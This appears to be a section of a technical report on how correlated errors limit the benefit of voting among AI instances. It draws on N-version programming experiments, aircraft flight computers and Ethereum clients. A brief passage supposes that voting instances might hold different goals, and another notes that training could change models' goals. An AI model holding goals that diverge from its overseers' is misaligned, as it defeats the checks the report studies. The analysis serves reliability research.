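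### Why correlation between pairs does not determine the co-failure rate

The co-failure rate, β, is the share of cases in which every instance is wrong. A system that chooses among its instances' answers cannot be right in those cases, so its accuracy is at most 1 − β. Chen (2026) points out in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that this limit applies both to voting and to a router that sends each question to one model.

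Pairwise correlations cannot determine β when there are three or more models. The table shows an example, adapted from Chen's proof, with models X, Y and Z and four equally common questions.

| Question | Models that are wrong in pool 1 | Models that are wrong in pool 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | X, Y and Z |
| 2 | X and Y | X |
| 3 | X and Z | Y |
| 4 | Y and Z | Z |

In both pools, every model is wrong on half the questions and every pair is wrong together on a quarter of them, as independence predicts. So φ is 0 for every pair, and the formula gives three effective votes for each pool. But β is 0 in pool 1 and 25% in pool 2. Although pool 1 has the lower β, its majority vote is wrong on 75% of the questions, compared with 25% in pool 2. A designer therefore has to measure both β and the error rate of the vote.

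*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, so β, the share of questions that every model got wrong, was 1.6%. But the majority vote was wrong on 15.7% of the questions, while the best single model was wrong on 9.5%. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option.

Chen tested how well pairwise correlations predict β, using 67 models from 21 providers and 330 problems from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. Chen fitted a hidden-score model with a separate correlation for each pair, chosen to match how often that pair failed together. It predicted a β of 0.023, which corresponds to seven or eight problems that every model would miss. There were actually 17 such problems, which gives a β of 0.052.

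With only 17 such problems, the 95% confidence interval for β runs from 0.030 to 0.081. The measured rate is probably higher than the pairwise correlations imply, but the size of the excess is uncertain. Chen attributes the excess to problems that all the models fail, which pairwise correlations cannot represent. The excess grew with the size of the pool. A simpler hidden-score model was exact for a pool of two but underestimated β by a factor of about 2.5 for all 67.

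Such predictions depend on which correlation is used. On MATH-500, the average correlation was 0.53 between the models' records of right and wrong answers but 0.78 between their hidden scores. Putting 0.53 into the hidden-score model would make the observed β look 32 times too large. Chen made this mistake in an earlier version of the analysis.

β also depends on the form of the answer. On multiple-choice science questions from the GPQA-Diamond benchmark, Chen found no question among 130 that all 52 models missed. When 18 models answered questions from the same set without seeing the options, all of them missed 10 out of 79. One reason is that in a large pool some model can pick the right option by luck. A low β on multiple-choice questions is therefore weak evidence that a population can write a sound repair plan.

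An average correlation can also hide a weak group within the panel. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors were concentrated in a few judges, the measured correlation could fall while the majority vote became less reliable. A designer tracking only φ would mistake this for an improvement.

### How to measure a population

A designer can avoid these problems by counting joint failures directly. This requires questions that have known answers and that nobody has used to train, tune or choose the instances. The mix of questions should match real use, because a failure rate from one setting may not hold in another. Every instance answers every question using the working system's prompts, tools and answer format, and the evaluator records the answers before the instances discuss them.

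The result is a table with a row for each question and a column for each instance. The designer can use it to count the questions that each instance gets wrong, that the voting rule gets wrong, and that every instance gets wrong. The table also helps to estimate e in He and Yu's condition, where e is the largest number of instances that follow the protocol but will approve the same invalid action. Someone should recheck the answer key for every question that all the instances miss, because an error in the key looks like a shared mistake. In a test on programming problems, Chen guarded against this by keeping only problems for which the grader accepted a known correct solution.

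Wrong approvals and wrong refusals need separate counts because the two mistakes are rarely equally serious and, as Li and Hai found, the correlation can differ between good and bad cases. They used half of their test items to estimate error rates and correlations, and the other half to check the predictions. When they chose the number of approvals required based on these estimates and the seriousness of each mistake, the expected loss was about 16% lower than with a simple majority. Roughly four-fifths of that gain came from accounting for the seriousness of each mistake, and the rest from modelling the correlations.

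The last step is to put an exact confidence interval around each joint-failure count. The Clopper-Pearson method finds the range of true rates under which the observed count would not be surprising. If the seven instances vote on 1,000 invalid requests for write access and the vote wrongly approves four, the observed rate is 0.4% and the 95% interval runs from about 0.1% to 1.0%. A cautious designer plans for the upper limit. Chen uses the lower limit of β to cap the gain that any way of choosing among the models' answers could offer over the best single model.

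The sample size in this calculation is 1,000, the number of requests. Treating the 7,000 votes as separate observations would make the result look more certain than it is. In up to 28% of the comparisons that Hossain and colleagues ran, counting every vote as independent produced a statistically significant difference that disappeared when they counted each item once.

Such a test is affordable for ordinary error rates. Chen's large-scale runs on mathematics and science questions cost about $111 in model fees. The designer should repeat the test when an instance or its prompt changes, because the old count came from a different population.

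### Where measurement breaks down

Counting joint failures cannot rule out faults too rare to appear in the sample. If a population handles n cases without a joint failure, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n, so 3,000 such cases show only that the rate is probably below one in 1,000. For 99% confidence, Littlewood and colleagues calculate that it takes about 4,600 failure-free cases to support a limit of one in 1,000, and 46,000 to support one in 10,000. Engineers completed a test of the larger size on the protection software of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor. But a population of AI systems that makes irreversible decisions may need a failure rate far below one in 10,000.

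Testing each instance separately and multiplying the failure rates gives the rate at which they fail together, but only if they fail independently. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) examines this method for self-driving cars. In the paper's most favourable case, testing safety directly would take 1.5 trillion labelled video frames, while testing two independent systems separately would take about 52 million.

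The saving depends on the correlation between the systems' failures, φ, being almost zero. If each of two systems fails with a small probability p, they fail together with probability of about φp + p². Suppose p is one in 1,000 and the goal is a joint failure rate of one in a million. Independent systems would meet it, but a φ of only 0.01 makes joint failure eleven times too common. To come close to the goal, φ must be no more than about 0.001. Gottschalk and colleagues show that demonstrating such a low correlation takes about as much data as testing the pair directly. Here, either test would need millions of cases.

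Questions of value may have no answer key. Kohli acknowledges that when people disagree strongly, the majority's label may express a common preference rather than a correct answer. Li and colleagues instead compare the spread of a panel's answers with the spread of human answers. Their 32 judges reproduced the human spread about as well as two to four randomly chosen people would. This comparison can show whether a panel represents a group of people, but someone must first decide whose answers to include.

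Suppose the seven instances have to decide how much risk to the public justifies a cheaper repair. An evaluator can measure how often they agree, but without a standard for the right answer, there are no errors to correlate. Even with an agreed standard, a low φ could mean either that the instances have different blind spots or that they have different goals, since instances with different goals may also depart from the standard on different questions.

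## Choosing what to vary between instances

When instances fail together too often, a designer can make some of them differently. Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs*, call this a "diversity-seeking decision" because engineers often confuse the decision with the failure diversity it is meant to produce.

Littlewood and Strigini, who wrote for Britain's nuclear power companies, found little statistical evidence about which choices of what to vary work. There are too many combinations to test, a controlled experiment needs many versions of one program, and a result for one program may not hold for the next. AI has made the versions easy to produce, but results from one task still may not hold for another.

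The table lists the main options for AI instances, roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive.

| What varies | What the designer has to do | Evidence about shared failures |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed for sampling | Run the same model again | Good evidence of very little benefit |
| Prompt | Write several prompts | Small or uncertain benefit |
| Programming language, if the instances write software | Ask for several languages | Little benefit in one experiment |
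| Fine-tuning data | Train one model further on several data sets | No good evidence |
| Model family | Run models from several developers | Errors less alike than between copies, but still strongly shared |
| Architecture | Use models with different internal structures | Some evidence for similar designs, no good evidence for very different ones |
| Training corpus | Train models from scratch on different text | No good evidence |

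### Random seeds and prompts

Changing the random seed only draws another answer from the same model, which adds little to a vote. Raising the sampling temperature does not help much either. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* tested this on Fermi problems, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate. In four models, raising the temperature from 0.4 to 1.0 more than quadrupled the spread among the answers, but the error of ten combined answers changed by about 1% at most because the answers still centred on nearly the same wrong value.

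A seed can also set a network's starting values before training. Varying this seed requires a full training run for each instance, and there is no good evidence of how much it reduces shared failures among large language models.

Different prompts can make instances sound more different than they are. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, gave agents personas such as "an expert mathematician" or "a careful logician". When the agents all ran on one model, personas raised the highest accuracy that voting reached at any team size only from 65.5% to 66.0%. On a set of science questions, personas increased the variety of the agents' written reasoning about three times as much as mixing models did, but they raised the vote's accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for mixing models.

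Personas helped more when the models already differed. Mixing three models gave a best accuracy of 71.5%, and adding personas raised it to 76.9%. The models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the gain may not carry over to stronger systems.

A prompt can also change the method an instance uses. In the Fermi tests, five agents each received a different template for breaking a problem into parts. Their combined error fell by 4.6%, but this was not statistically significant after correcting for the six prompt changes tried. When another change required the models to list factors for a calculator to multiply, the share of answers wrong by more than a factor of 100 rose from 52% to 67%.

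### Twenty-seven programmers and one specification

Instances that write software can use different programming languages but still work from the same specification. Littlewood and Strigini would not put much trust in writing one version in C and another in assembly language as a defence against mistakes in the specification. Differences in the overall approach usually lead to differences in the code, but the reverse is not true. Littlewood and Strigini still see low-level variety as useful against faults in tools that developers cannot control. Airliner electronics, for example, need different microprocessors because the available chips are complex and notorious for bugs.

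Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), held the programming language constant and looked for inputs on which separately written programs failed together. They asked 27 students at two universities to write the same program in Pascal without communicating with each other. The program decides whether to authorise the launch of a missile interceptor. It checks a set of radar points against 15 conditions, many of them geometric, and combines the results under rules supplied with the input.

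Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. According to *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a post on the software engineering blog Shape of Code, each program had a different set of tests so that the screening would not remove faults that several programs shared. All 27 programs then ran on the same million random inputs. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 output bits differed from a reference program's.

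To calculate how many joint failures independence would predict, let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which program i fails. The probability that no program fails on an input is

P₀ = ∏(1 − pᵢ),

and the probability that exactly one fails is

P₁ = Σ pᵢ ∏(1 − pⱼ), where the product runs over every other program j.

The probability that two or more fail is therefore 1 − P₀ − P₁. Multiplying this by a million gives an expected 127 joint failures. Shape of Code reports 1,255 actual joint failures, about ten times as many.

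The individual programs were very reliable, but their failures were not independent. Knight and Leveson concluded that engineers should use N-version programming with care and include dependent errors when they calculate its reliability. Later analysis traced most of the joint failures to a few kinds of fault, mainly in the geometry.

Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The use of students is a reasonable concern. Shape of Code points out that programs in later studies had much lower error rates, and suggests that the students' inexperience explains the difference. But inexperience affects how often programs fail more than whether they fail together, and later experiments also found shared mistakes.

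### The same program written by coding agents

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the original specification to AI coding agents. A coding agent combines a language model with a harness, the software through which the model edits files and runs programs. Ron and colleagues used five harnesses, 23 models and three languages (Pascal, Python and Rust). Each of the 69 combinations produced one program, and 48 of the programs passed 200 random tests. Twelve of the other 21 programs lacked the required file, five crashed and four gave wrong answers.

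The 48 programs then ran on a million random inputs, and 27 of them never failed. At least two programs failed on 429 of the inputs, but only 115 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently. The published counts exactly fit a pattern in which 18 programs failed together on 419 inputs, two others failed together on ten more, and no two programs failed together on any other input.

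The main cause was a mistake in geometry. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a much smaller circle can sometimes contain them. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle through all three has radius 13. If the given radius is 6, a program with this mistake wrongly reports that the points do not fit.

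The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several vendors' agents. Among pairs of failing programs in different languages, 55% failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 63% of pairs in the same language. Changing the harness had a similarly small effect, with 55% for pairs from different harnesses and 65% for pairs from the same one. None of the 11 programs from OpenAI's Codex failed, so the choice of agent greatly affected reliability, even though varying it among the other agents did little to make programs fail on different inputs.

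Some failures came from an ambiguity in the specification, which allows a programmer to test an angle in two ways. The two tests are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different results in borderline cases, because the program treats nearly equal numbers as equal. Such a "failure" may only mean that a program and the reference are based on different readings of the specification. Clarifying the text would help every version at once.

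Ron and colleagues then simulated majority votes in all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. But one program failed 10,469 times, which was 56% of all the failures by the 48 programs. Two sound programs can outvote it, so much of the gain came from masking its failures. Without it, the average is about 173 failures for a single program and 123 for a group of three, so voting removes 29% of failures, compared with 66% when the bad program is included.

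The bad program also makes the failures look more independent than they were. Its many failures would often coincide with other programs' failures by chance, which raises the number of coincident failures expected under independence. Leaving it out lowers the expected number from 115 to about 31, while the actual number stays at 429.

Most of the failures that survived voting came from groups of three that included at least two of the 18 programs that failed together. Such groups made up 31% of all groups, and each failed on all 419 shared inputs. A vote of all 48 programs would have outvoted those 18 and, by the same counts, been right on every one of the million inputs. The shared mistake therefore caused failures in small groups, so a designer who chooses only three versions needs to know which ones share it.

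The experiment has two limits. Each combination produced only one program, so nobody can tell whether the same agent would have repeated its mistake on a second attempt. The specification has also been public for decades, so some of the models may have been trained on it or on programs written for it.

### Fine-tuning data and model families

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. It costs far less than training a new model, which makes it attractive for varying instances, but there is no good evidence that copies fine-tuned on different data fail on different inputs. A designer could test this by fine-tuning several copies of one model on separate data sets and counting their joint failures before and after. Fine-tuning seems unlikely to greatly reduce joint failures that come from the original training, because it leaves much of what the model learned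 in place.

Much more is known about using different models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions and on a task of rating job applicants. They measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. On the Helm leaderboard, with 71 models, the average was 60%, whereas random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, with 349 models, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

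Random choice is a low standard, because question writers usually make some wrong options more tempting than others. The measure also leaves out how often two models err on the same question. The measure still matters for voting, because matching errors are harder to outvote.

Kim and colleagues then estimated which features of a pair of models predicted more agreement on wrong answers. A shared developer added 6.6 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2.2 on Helm. A shared base architecture added 7.6 points on HuggingFace, the only data set that recorded it. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, agreement was 5 points higher on HuggingFace and 13.5 points higher on Helm, about six times the effect of a shared developer there.

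More accurate models may agree more because they already answer the ordinary questions correctly. The questions they still miss could have unusually tempting wrong options or errors in the answer key. Whatever the reason, replacing each member with a better model may make the remaining errors more alike, even though there are fewer of them.

In a simulated job market, Kim and colleagues let each of 20 firms use a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interview the top quarter. About 20% of applicants received no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if the firms had ranked applicants independently at random. Some of this agreement may have been correct, since some applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, but even with different models, the 20 firms gave applicants far fewer than 20 independent chances.

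### How much the developer matters

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* found no such family effect. Among its 15 open-weight models from nine lineages, errors were not distinguishably more correlated within families than between them. This does not contradict Kim and colleagues, because an effect of a few percentage points is hard to detect with 15 models, and numerical estimates may depend less on a developer's training choices than multiple-choice answers do.

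Other data show a larger effect. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, tested 12 models on medical questions and estimated the correlation between their hidden scores, as Li and Hai did. It was about 0.7 to 0.8 within a family and 0.4 to 0.5 between families. On general knowledge questions, the correlation was about 0.8 among OpenAI's models and 0.6 to 0.7 between families. Because OpenAI supplied five of the models in each test, these results may reflect OpenAI's practices more than a general rule.

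In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, models' answers grouped by ability rather than by developer. Claude Opus answered more like Google's Gemini than like Claude Sonnet. But this comparison provides little evidence about whether a shared developer leads to shared mistakes, because it counted agreement on right answers as well as wrong ones. Two models that are each right 90% of the time must agree on at least 80% of questions.

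The safest reading is that adding a different model is usually better than adding another copy, and that how much a different developer helps depends on the task. In the Fermi tests, using a different model reduced the correlation between errors, but choosing one from a different family made no visible difference.

Evidence about architecture is weaker. Most current language models are variants of one design, the transformer, so Kim and colleagues could compare only fairly similar architectures. Models with the same base architecture also often start from the same trained weights, so the 7.6-point effect may partly come from those shared weights. There is no good evidence on how often a language model fails together with a radically different system, such as a hand-written set of rules, on the kind of judgment designers would use a population of AI instances to make.

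There is also no good evidence about separate training corpora, the most expensive option. Developers rarely publish their full training data, and much of it comes from the same public web. The Fermi researchers could not determine why different models erred in the same direction on the same questions. Similar training text could explain it, but so could misleading questions or a faulty answer key. The researchers flagged 5.5% of the questions as possibly having wrong answers, and removing these made little difference. If the questions mislead models, even a completely separate corpus may not prevent the shared errors.

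### Mixed teams and the best single model

Studies of mixed teams seem to disagree about whether mixing helps, largely because they use different baselines. Yang and colleagues found that two agents with different models and personas slightly outperformed 16 identical agents, by 67.7% to 65.3%. The 65.3% is an average over three runs, each with a different model. A designer who knew which model was best would use that one, and the result does not show that the mixed pair beats 16 agents that all use the best model.

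The 15 models tested on the Colombian law benchmark had an average accuracy of 74.6%. Their majority vote was almost ten percentage points more accurate than that average, but six points less accurate than the best single model.

The Fermi tests gave a similar result on a larger scale. A mixture of five models of similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than teams made from each model alone. The researchers also tested all 4,928 mixtures of two to five models, and none was significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model. Among the five-model mixtures, the team's error was almost perfectly correlated with its members' average accuracy (magnitude 0.98) and hardly correlated with how similar their errors were (−0.10).

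Mixing can also harm systems that combine text. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, proposed layers of different models in which each model works from the answers of the layer before. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, replaced the different models with repeated samples from the best one. Their method, Self-MoA, scored 6.6% higher than the mixed version on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of responses to open-ended requests, and 3.8% higher on average across tests of knowledge, code and mathematics. Mixing usually lowered the average quality of the answers being combined, which strongly affected the final result. Li, Lin and colleagues also identified some situations where mixing could help.

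This result applies more to drafting a repair plan than to voting on one. A model that merges several drafts can copy a mistake from a single weak draft, while voting discards a wrong answer that only a minority gives.

### Trading quality for diversity

A simple case shows when extra members improve a vote. Suppose a designer adds two models to the best available model, and the three vote on yes-or-no questions. The vote differs from the best model's answer only when both newcomers disagree with it. Voting is therefore better than using the best model alone only if

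P(best wrong, both newcomers right) > P(best right, both newcomers wrong).

If all errors are independent, the best model is right with probability p and each newcomer with probability q, the condition becomes

q/(1 − q) > √(p/(1 − p)).

Each added model must be more than 75% accurate if the best model is 90% accurate, and more than about 91% accurate if the best model is 99% accurate.

When models' errors are correlated, newcomers must be more accurate for a majority vote to beat the best model alone. Suppose the best model is right 90% of the time and each of two newcomers is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the vote is right 92.8% of the time. But if both newcomers are right in only 20% of the cases the best model gets wrong, and both are wrong in 3% of the cases it gets right, the vote is right 89.3% of the time, less often than the best model. A designer can count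 both kinds of case in the table of test results without estimating a correlation.

Turkmen and colleagues prove that if errors were independent, a designer should choose the most accurate models. Any reason to prefer a weaker model must therefore come from how errors depend on one another. On the medical questions, the five most accurate models, four of them from OpenAI, had a combined error rate of 17.0%. Selecting for the most new information at each step produced a group of strong models from several families, with an error rate of 16.3%. When models were instead penalised for giving similar answers, the group included several weak ones and its error rate levelled off at around 17.3%.

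These differences are small. The best single model had an error rate of 16.9% in one run, and even the best team of five barely improved on it. The teams also used a combining rule fitted to questions with known answers, and an operator may not have such questions for a new task.

Teng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Models Work Well Together?*, found a larger gain over a single model. They tested teams of three, drawn from 11 small open-weight models, on seven question sets. Sampling the best model three times gave an accuracy of 71.9%. Three models chosen at random did no better, even with a trained combining rule. The three most accurate models reached 74.7%, and teams chosen both to be accurate and to make different errors reached 75.5%. Most of the gain therefore came from using several good models, and seeking different errors added 0.8 points.

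Teng and colleagues' selection method weighted accuracy much more heavily than differences between models. On four of the seven sets it chose the same team as accuracy alone, so all the improvement came from the other three. They also found that the strongest models tended to be the most alike, so a slightly weaker model with different errors may be a better choice for the last place on a team.

The evidence favours finding strong candidates first and then choosing among them for different failures. However, all these tests measure average accuracy, while a redundant population may exist mainly to prevent a rare but disastrous mistake. Littlewood and Strigini note that, in theory, two poor development methods can produce a safer pair than two good ones if their failures differ enough, but they doubt that engineers could recognise such a case in practice. A weak model that seems to fail differently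 enough might still be useful for raising an alarm, without having an equal vote.

Combining several kinds of variation may also provide less benefit than the sum of their separate effects. Littlewood and Strigini warn that once two teams face sufficiently different problems, making their methods differ further may add nothing, and may even do harm by forcing one team to use worse tools.

### Hidden common ancestry

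Models with different names can be closely related. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the roughly 3,100 questions that both missed, differing on only about four. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. A Llama model that can process images gave the same wrong answer as an earlier Llama text model on 97% of the questions that both missed. That was less surprising, because Meta made both and probably built the image model on the text model's design.

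Models can come to share an ancestor in several ways. One developer may fine-tune another's model and sell it under a new name. Developers may also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation, and the new model can learn the stronger model's mistakes along with its correct answers. Two models can share a teacher even if neither developer has used the other's model. There is no good measurement of how much each route adds to joint failure, and Ron and colleagues' experiment could not separate the effects of shared training text from those of overlapping lineages.

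A designer should therefore ask suppliers which base models, teacher models and generated data they used. Comparing the models' wrong answers can then reveal connections that the suppliers did not disclose. Nearly every pair in Kim and colleagues' data agreed more often than chance, so the designer should compare each pair's agreement with that of other pairs of similar accuracy. If two models agree far more often than those pairs do, the designer should probably count them as one design. Low agreement is weaker evidence that two models are independent, since related models can share a fault that ordinary questions never trigger.

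Common ancestry also weakens supervision. Kim and colleagues used some models to grade others and found that the graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same developer. A grader that makes the same mistake as the model it grades will mark the wrong answer as correct.

### Training members to err differently

A designer could try to train models to fail differently instead of searching for ones that happen to. Littlewood and Strigini call deliberate differences between development processes "forced diversity". For AI, this could mean training a new member with extra emphasis on the questions that existing members get wrong, or adding a penalty whenever two members make the same mistake.

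Disagreement by itself is a poor target for such training because it can increase without making the combined answer more accurate. When a population averages numerical estimates, the squared error of the average equals the members' average squared error minus their spread, which is the average squared distance between each estimate and the group's average. If the true value is 10 and two members answer 8 and 10, their average is 9 and its squared error is 1. If training pushes the answers apart to 6 and 12, the average is still 9. The spread rises from 1 to 9, but the members' average squared error also rises by 8, from 2 to 10.

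The Fermi researchers tried to create useful differences inside one model without retraining it. They adjusted its internal activity in opposite directions in pairs of agents, for example pushing one towards working from the whole to the parts and the other towards the reverse. This changed the team's answers, but not its error or the correlation between its members. Skipping one layer of the network in every agent reduced the team's error by about 11% but did not make the agents more diverse. Both results come from one small model and 150 questions, so they are only leads for further work.

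There is no good evidence yet that training language models to make different mistakes reduces their joint failures on new tasks. A penalty on shared answers could teach a model to be wrong on easy questions, and a penalty on shared mistakes could teach it to choose a different wrong answer. Extra training on the other models' mistakes avoids this problem, but the benefit may not extend beyond the kinds of mistake in the training set. A designer would have to count joint failures on tasks not used in training, and check separately whether the training had changed the models' goals.

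## Building and maintaining dissimilar designs

After deciding what to vary, a designer must build several designs, test them and keep them working together through years of changes. Aircraft makers, NASA and the developers of the Ethereum blockchain have done this.

The first cost is development. Powell and colleagues cite a working system in which fault-tolerant software cost 42% to 71% more from functional specification to system test. That range excludes the cost of the requirements, which engineers wrote once for the whole system, and of everything after system test. Another study put the extra cost at 60%. Once a system is in use, engineers must change and retest every version each time the requirements change.

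*Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) gives a way to judge whether extra versions are worth their cost. If each version has a probability p of containing no faults, at least two out of three are fault-free with probability p²(3 − 2p). When p is 0.5, the result is also 0.5, so three versions are no safer than one. When p is 0.9, the chance that two or more of the three are faulty is 2.8%, compared with 10% for a single version. The formula assumes that a fault in one version does not make faults in the others more likely. It also ignores that two faulty versions may fail on different inputs, which would favour voting. Spending the same money on testing one version would raise p, so three versions are not necessarily the better purchase.

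Engineers can test diverse versions by running them on the same inputs and investigating every difference, which offsets part of the cost of building them. Bishop reports that this method found 31 of 33 known faults in one set of reactor protection programs. The method cannot reveal a fault that makes every version give the same wrong answer.

### Boeing's single program on three processors

The Boeing 777 entered service in 1995 with three primary flight computers, which turn the pilot's movements into commands for the control surfaces on the wings and tail. *Boeing B-777* (Bartley, 2001) explains how they vote. Each computer has three processing lanes that calculate the same commands, and two lanes can mark the third as failed. Each computer then compares its command with those of the other two and sends the middle value. If the three commands are 4.9, 5.0 and 12 degrees, all three send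 5.0.

Boeing originally assigned the software to three separate teams. Pilgrim (2002), an engineer at the company that made the computers, writes in *Boeing 777* that the teams were to use C, Ada and PL/M. Boeing later chose a single Ada program. Hill (1997), Boeing's chief engineer for the 777's embedded software, says in *Comments on aspects of Mary Schiavo's book "Flying Blind, Flying Safe"* that Boeing compiled this program for three different microprocessors. This protects against a fault in one type of chip or one compiler, but a mistake in the Ada code is present in all nine lanes. Bartley calls the lanes identical, which is true of their function and source code but not their processors.

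Boeing's main reason was that, in its experience, most errors begin with requirements that are wrong or that programmers misinterpret (Yeh, 1998, *Design considerations in Boeing 777 fly-by-wire computers*). Close communication between the people who write the requirements and those who write the software reduces misinterpretation, but strictly isolating the teams makes that communication harder.

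The Seattle Times' *Computer With Wings* (1995) describes a less orderly process. An unnamed source told the newspaper that the three teams kept asking Boeing to clarify its specifications, which slowed the work until Boeing settled on one program. Hill, defending a program he had been responsible for, accuses the newspaper of bias against Boeing and says that the company decided after long study, even though the change raised its short-term costs. The accounts are compatible, though, because unclear requirements would produce both the teams' questions and the concern that Yeh describes.

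Separate teams might not have prevented one early fault. On several test flights, sensors indicated that the rudder had moved about two degrees further than commanded, and the computers shut off all rudder control. The Seattle Times' source explained that the programmers had not anticipated how much the tail would flex. Three teams working from the same information about the tail could easily have made the same mistake.

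Redundancy also lets an airline postpone repairs. Bartley states that a 777 may carry passengers for ten days with two failed lanes in different computers, or for one day with a whole computer out of action. But a failure masked by the rest of the system can persist and cause trouble later. Johnson and Holloway, in *The Dangers of Failure Masking in Fault-Tolerant Software*, examine a 777 that suffered a serious upset on autopilot in August 2005, after a software fault let in data from an accelerometer already known to be faulty. An operator of AI instances should therefore record and investigate every outvoted answer, even when the vote was correct.

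### Airbus's simpler second computer

Airbus uses different software as well as different processors. Powell and colleagues describe the A320, in which two types of computer from different manufacturers can control pitch. Each type runs two different programs, one to issue commands and one to check them, so there are four pitch-control programs. If the two programs in a computer disagree by too much, the computer disconnects itself and another takes over. This arrangement does not need a majority, but it can disconnect a healthy computer if the permitted difference is too small.

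Later Airbus aircraft have primary and secondary computers with different functional specifications, according to *Airbus Fly-by-Wire* (Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris). The secondary computers perform fewer functions, which makes their software simpler and, in the engineers' view, more robust. An AI population could copy this by keeping a small, restricted system ready to take over when its more capable instances fail.

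Traverse and his colleagues report two flights on which having different types of computer helped. On an A320, an air-conditioning failure raised the temperature and disabled both computers of one type, because a batch of them contained a component with the wrong temperature range. On an A340, an unusual failure of one component temporarily trapped the logic of all three primary computers. Both failures began in hardware, so they are stronger evidence for dissimilar equipment than for separately written software.

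### The Space Shuttle's independent backup

According to *Top-Level Design Drivers/Requirements*, the Space Shuttle was too unstable for anyone to fly without its computers, even briefly, during ascent or the aerodynamic part of re-entry. IBM wrote the program that the four primary computers shared. Sklaroff, in *Redundancy Management Technique for Space Shuttle Computers*, describes how these four identified a failed computer to the crew. Rockwell separately wrote the program for the fifth computer, a backup, to guard against a mistake in IBM's program.

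About 20 minutes before the first Shuttle launch, planned for 10 April 1981, the backup failed to synchronise with the primary computers, and NASA postponed the flight by two days. John Garman, a NASA software engineer, later explained that a change to a delay in the primary program had created a chance of about one in 67, each time the computers started, that some of their processes would run one cycle out of step with others. The backup followed the primary computers by listening for their data at expected times, so when this happened it stopped accepting the data. The four primary computers agreed with one another, so comparing them did not reveal the fault, but restarting them cleared it.

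A backup with a different design has to coordinate with the primary system, and each connection between them can have its own faults. Testers who start a system only a few dozen times could easily miss a fault that has a one in 67 chance of appearing at each startup.

### Ethereum's competing clients

Ethereum is a network that maintains a shared record of transactions. Its members, called validators, deposit the network's currency, ether, as a stake. They vote on new blocks of transactions, and each vote counts in proportion to the stake behind it. Every validator runs software called a client, and several teams each write their own client to a common specification.

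Once validators with two thirds of the stake have voted for a block, it becomes final and clients will no longer reverse it. The effect of a faulty client therefore depends on how much stake the validators running it hold.

| Share of stake using the faulty client | If the client stops voting | If the client accepts an invalid block |
|---|---|---|
| Less than one third | The others can still finalise blocks | The others can finalise the valid chain |
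| Between one third and two thirds | Finality stops | Neither chain can become final |
| More than two thirds | Finality stops | The invalid chain can become final |

In the last case, the faulty validators reach two thirds of the stake on their own, and the correct clients cannot outvote them. These limits resemble the 3f + 1 rule for arbitrary faults, but they are based on shares of stake rather than the number of members.

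The network-wide Fusaka upgrade took effect on 3 December 2025. At about 02:45 UTC the next day, nearly all computers running the Prysm client began to run out of processing capacity. Prysm's *Mainnet postmortems* traces the failure to votes from validators that had probably fallen behind the network. These votes referred to a block from the previous epoch (an epoch lasts about six minutes). To check them, Prysm repeated earlier calculations to rebuild an old state of the network, and some computers attempted this more than 700 times at once for the same point in the chain.

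The disruption lasted 42 epochs, or about four and a half hours. Validators missed 248 of 1,344 possible blocks (18.5%) and about 382 ether in rewards. Voting participation fell as low as 75%, but this was still above two thirds, so the other clients could keep finalising blocks and users noticed little. The fix was a setting already in Prysm but off by default. The developers announced it at 04:34, and participation passed 95% at 07:12. The faulty code had run on test networks for a month without meeting the conditions that triggered the failure.

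Client diversity had given less protection in May 2023, when finality stopped on two consecutive days, for four epochs and then for nine. Participation fell to 40% on the first day and 30.7% on the second, although Prysm ran only about a third of the network. Votes for old blocks overloaded both Prysm and another client, Teku. A third client, Lighthouse, discarded these votes and kept working, but it was also one of the clients that sent them, as part of its standard behaviour when other software it depended on stopped responding.

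Prysm's developers judged that discarding the votes was the better choice in 2023, but that it would have caused trouble if the network had split into competing chains. The teams had prepared for different emergencies, so having both designs gave the population some protection against either one.

### When correct versions disagree

Voting can fail even when no version is faulty. In 1989, Susan Brilliant, John Knight and Nancy Leveson called this the consistent comparison problem. Separately written programs may calculate in a different order or round differently, so they get slightly different values for the same quantity. The difference is harmless until the programs compare their values with a threshold. If the values fall on opposite sides of it, the programs can produce different outputs.

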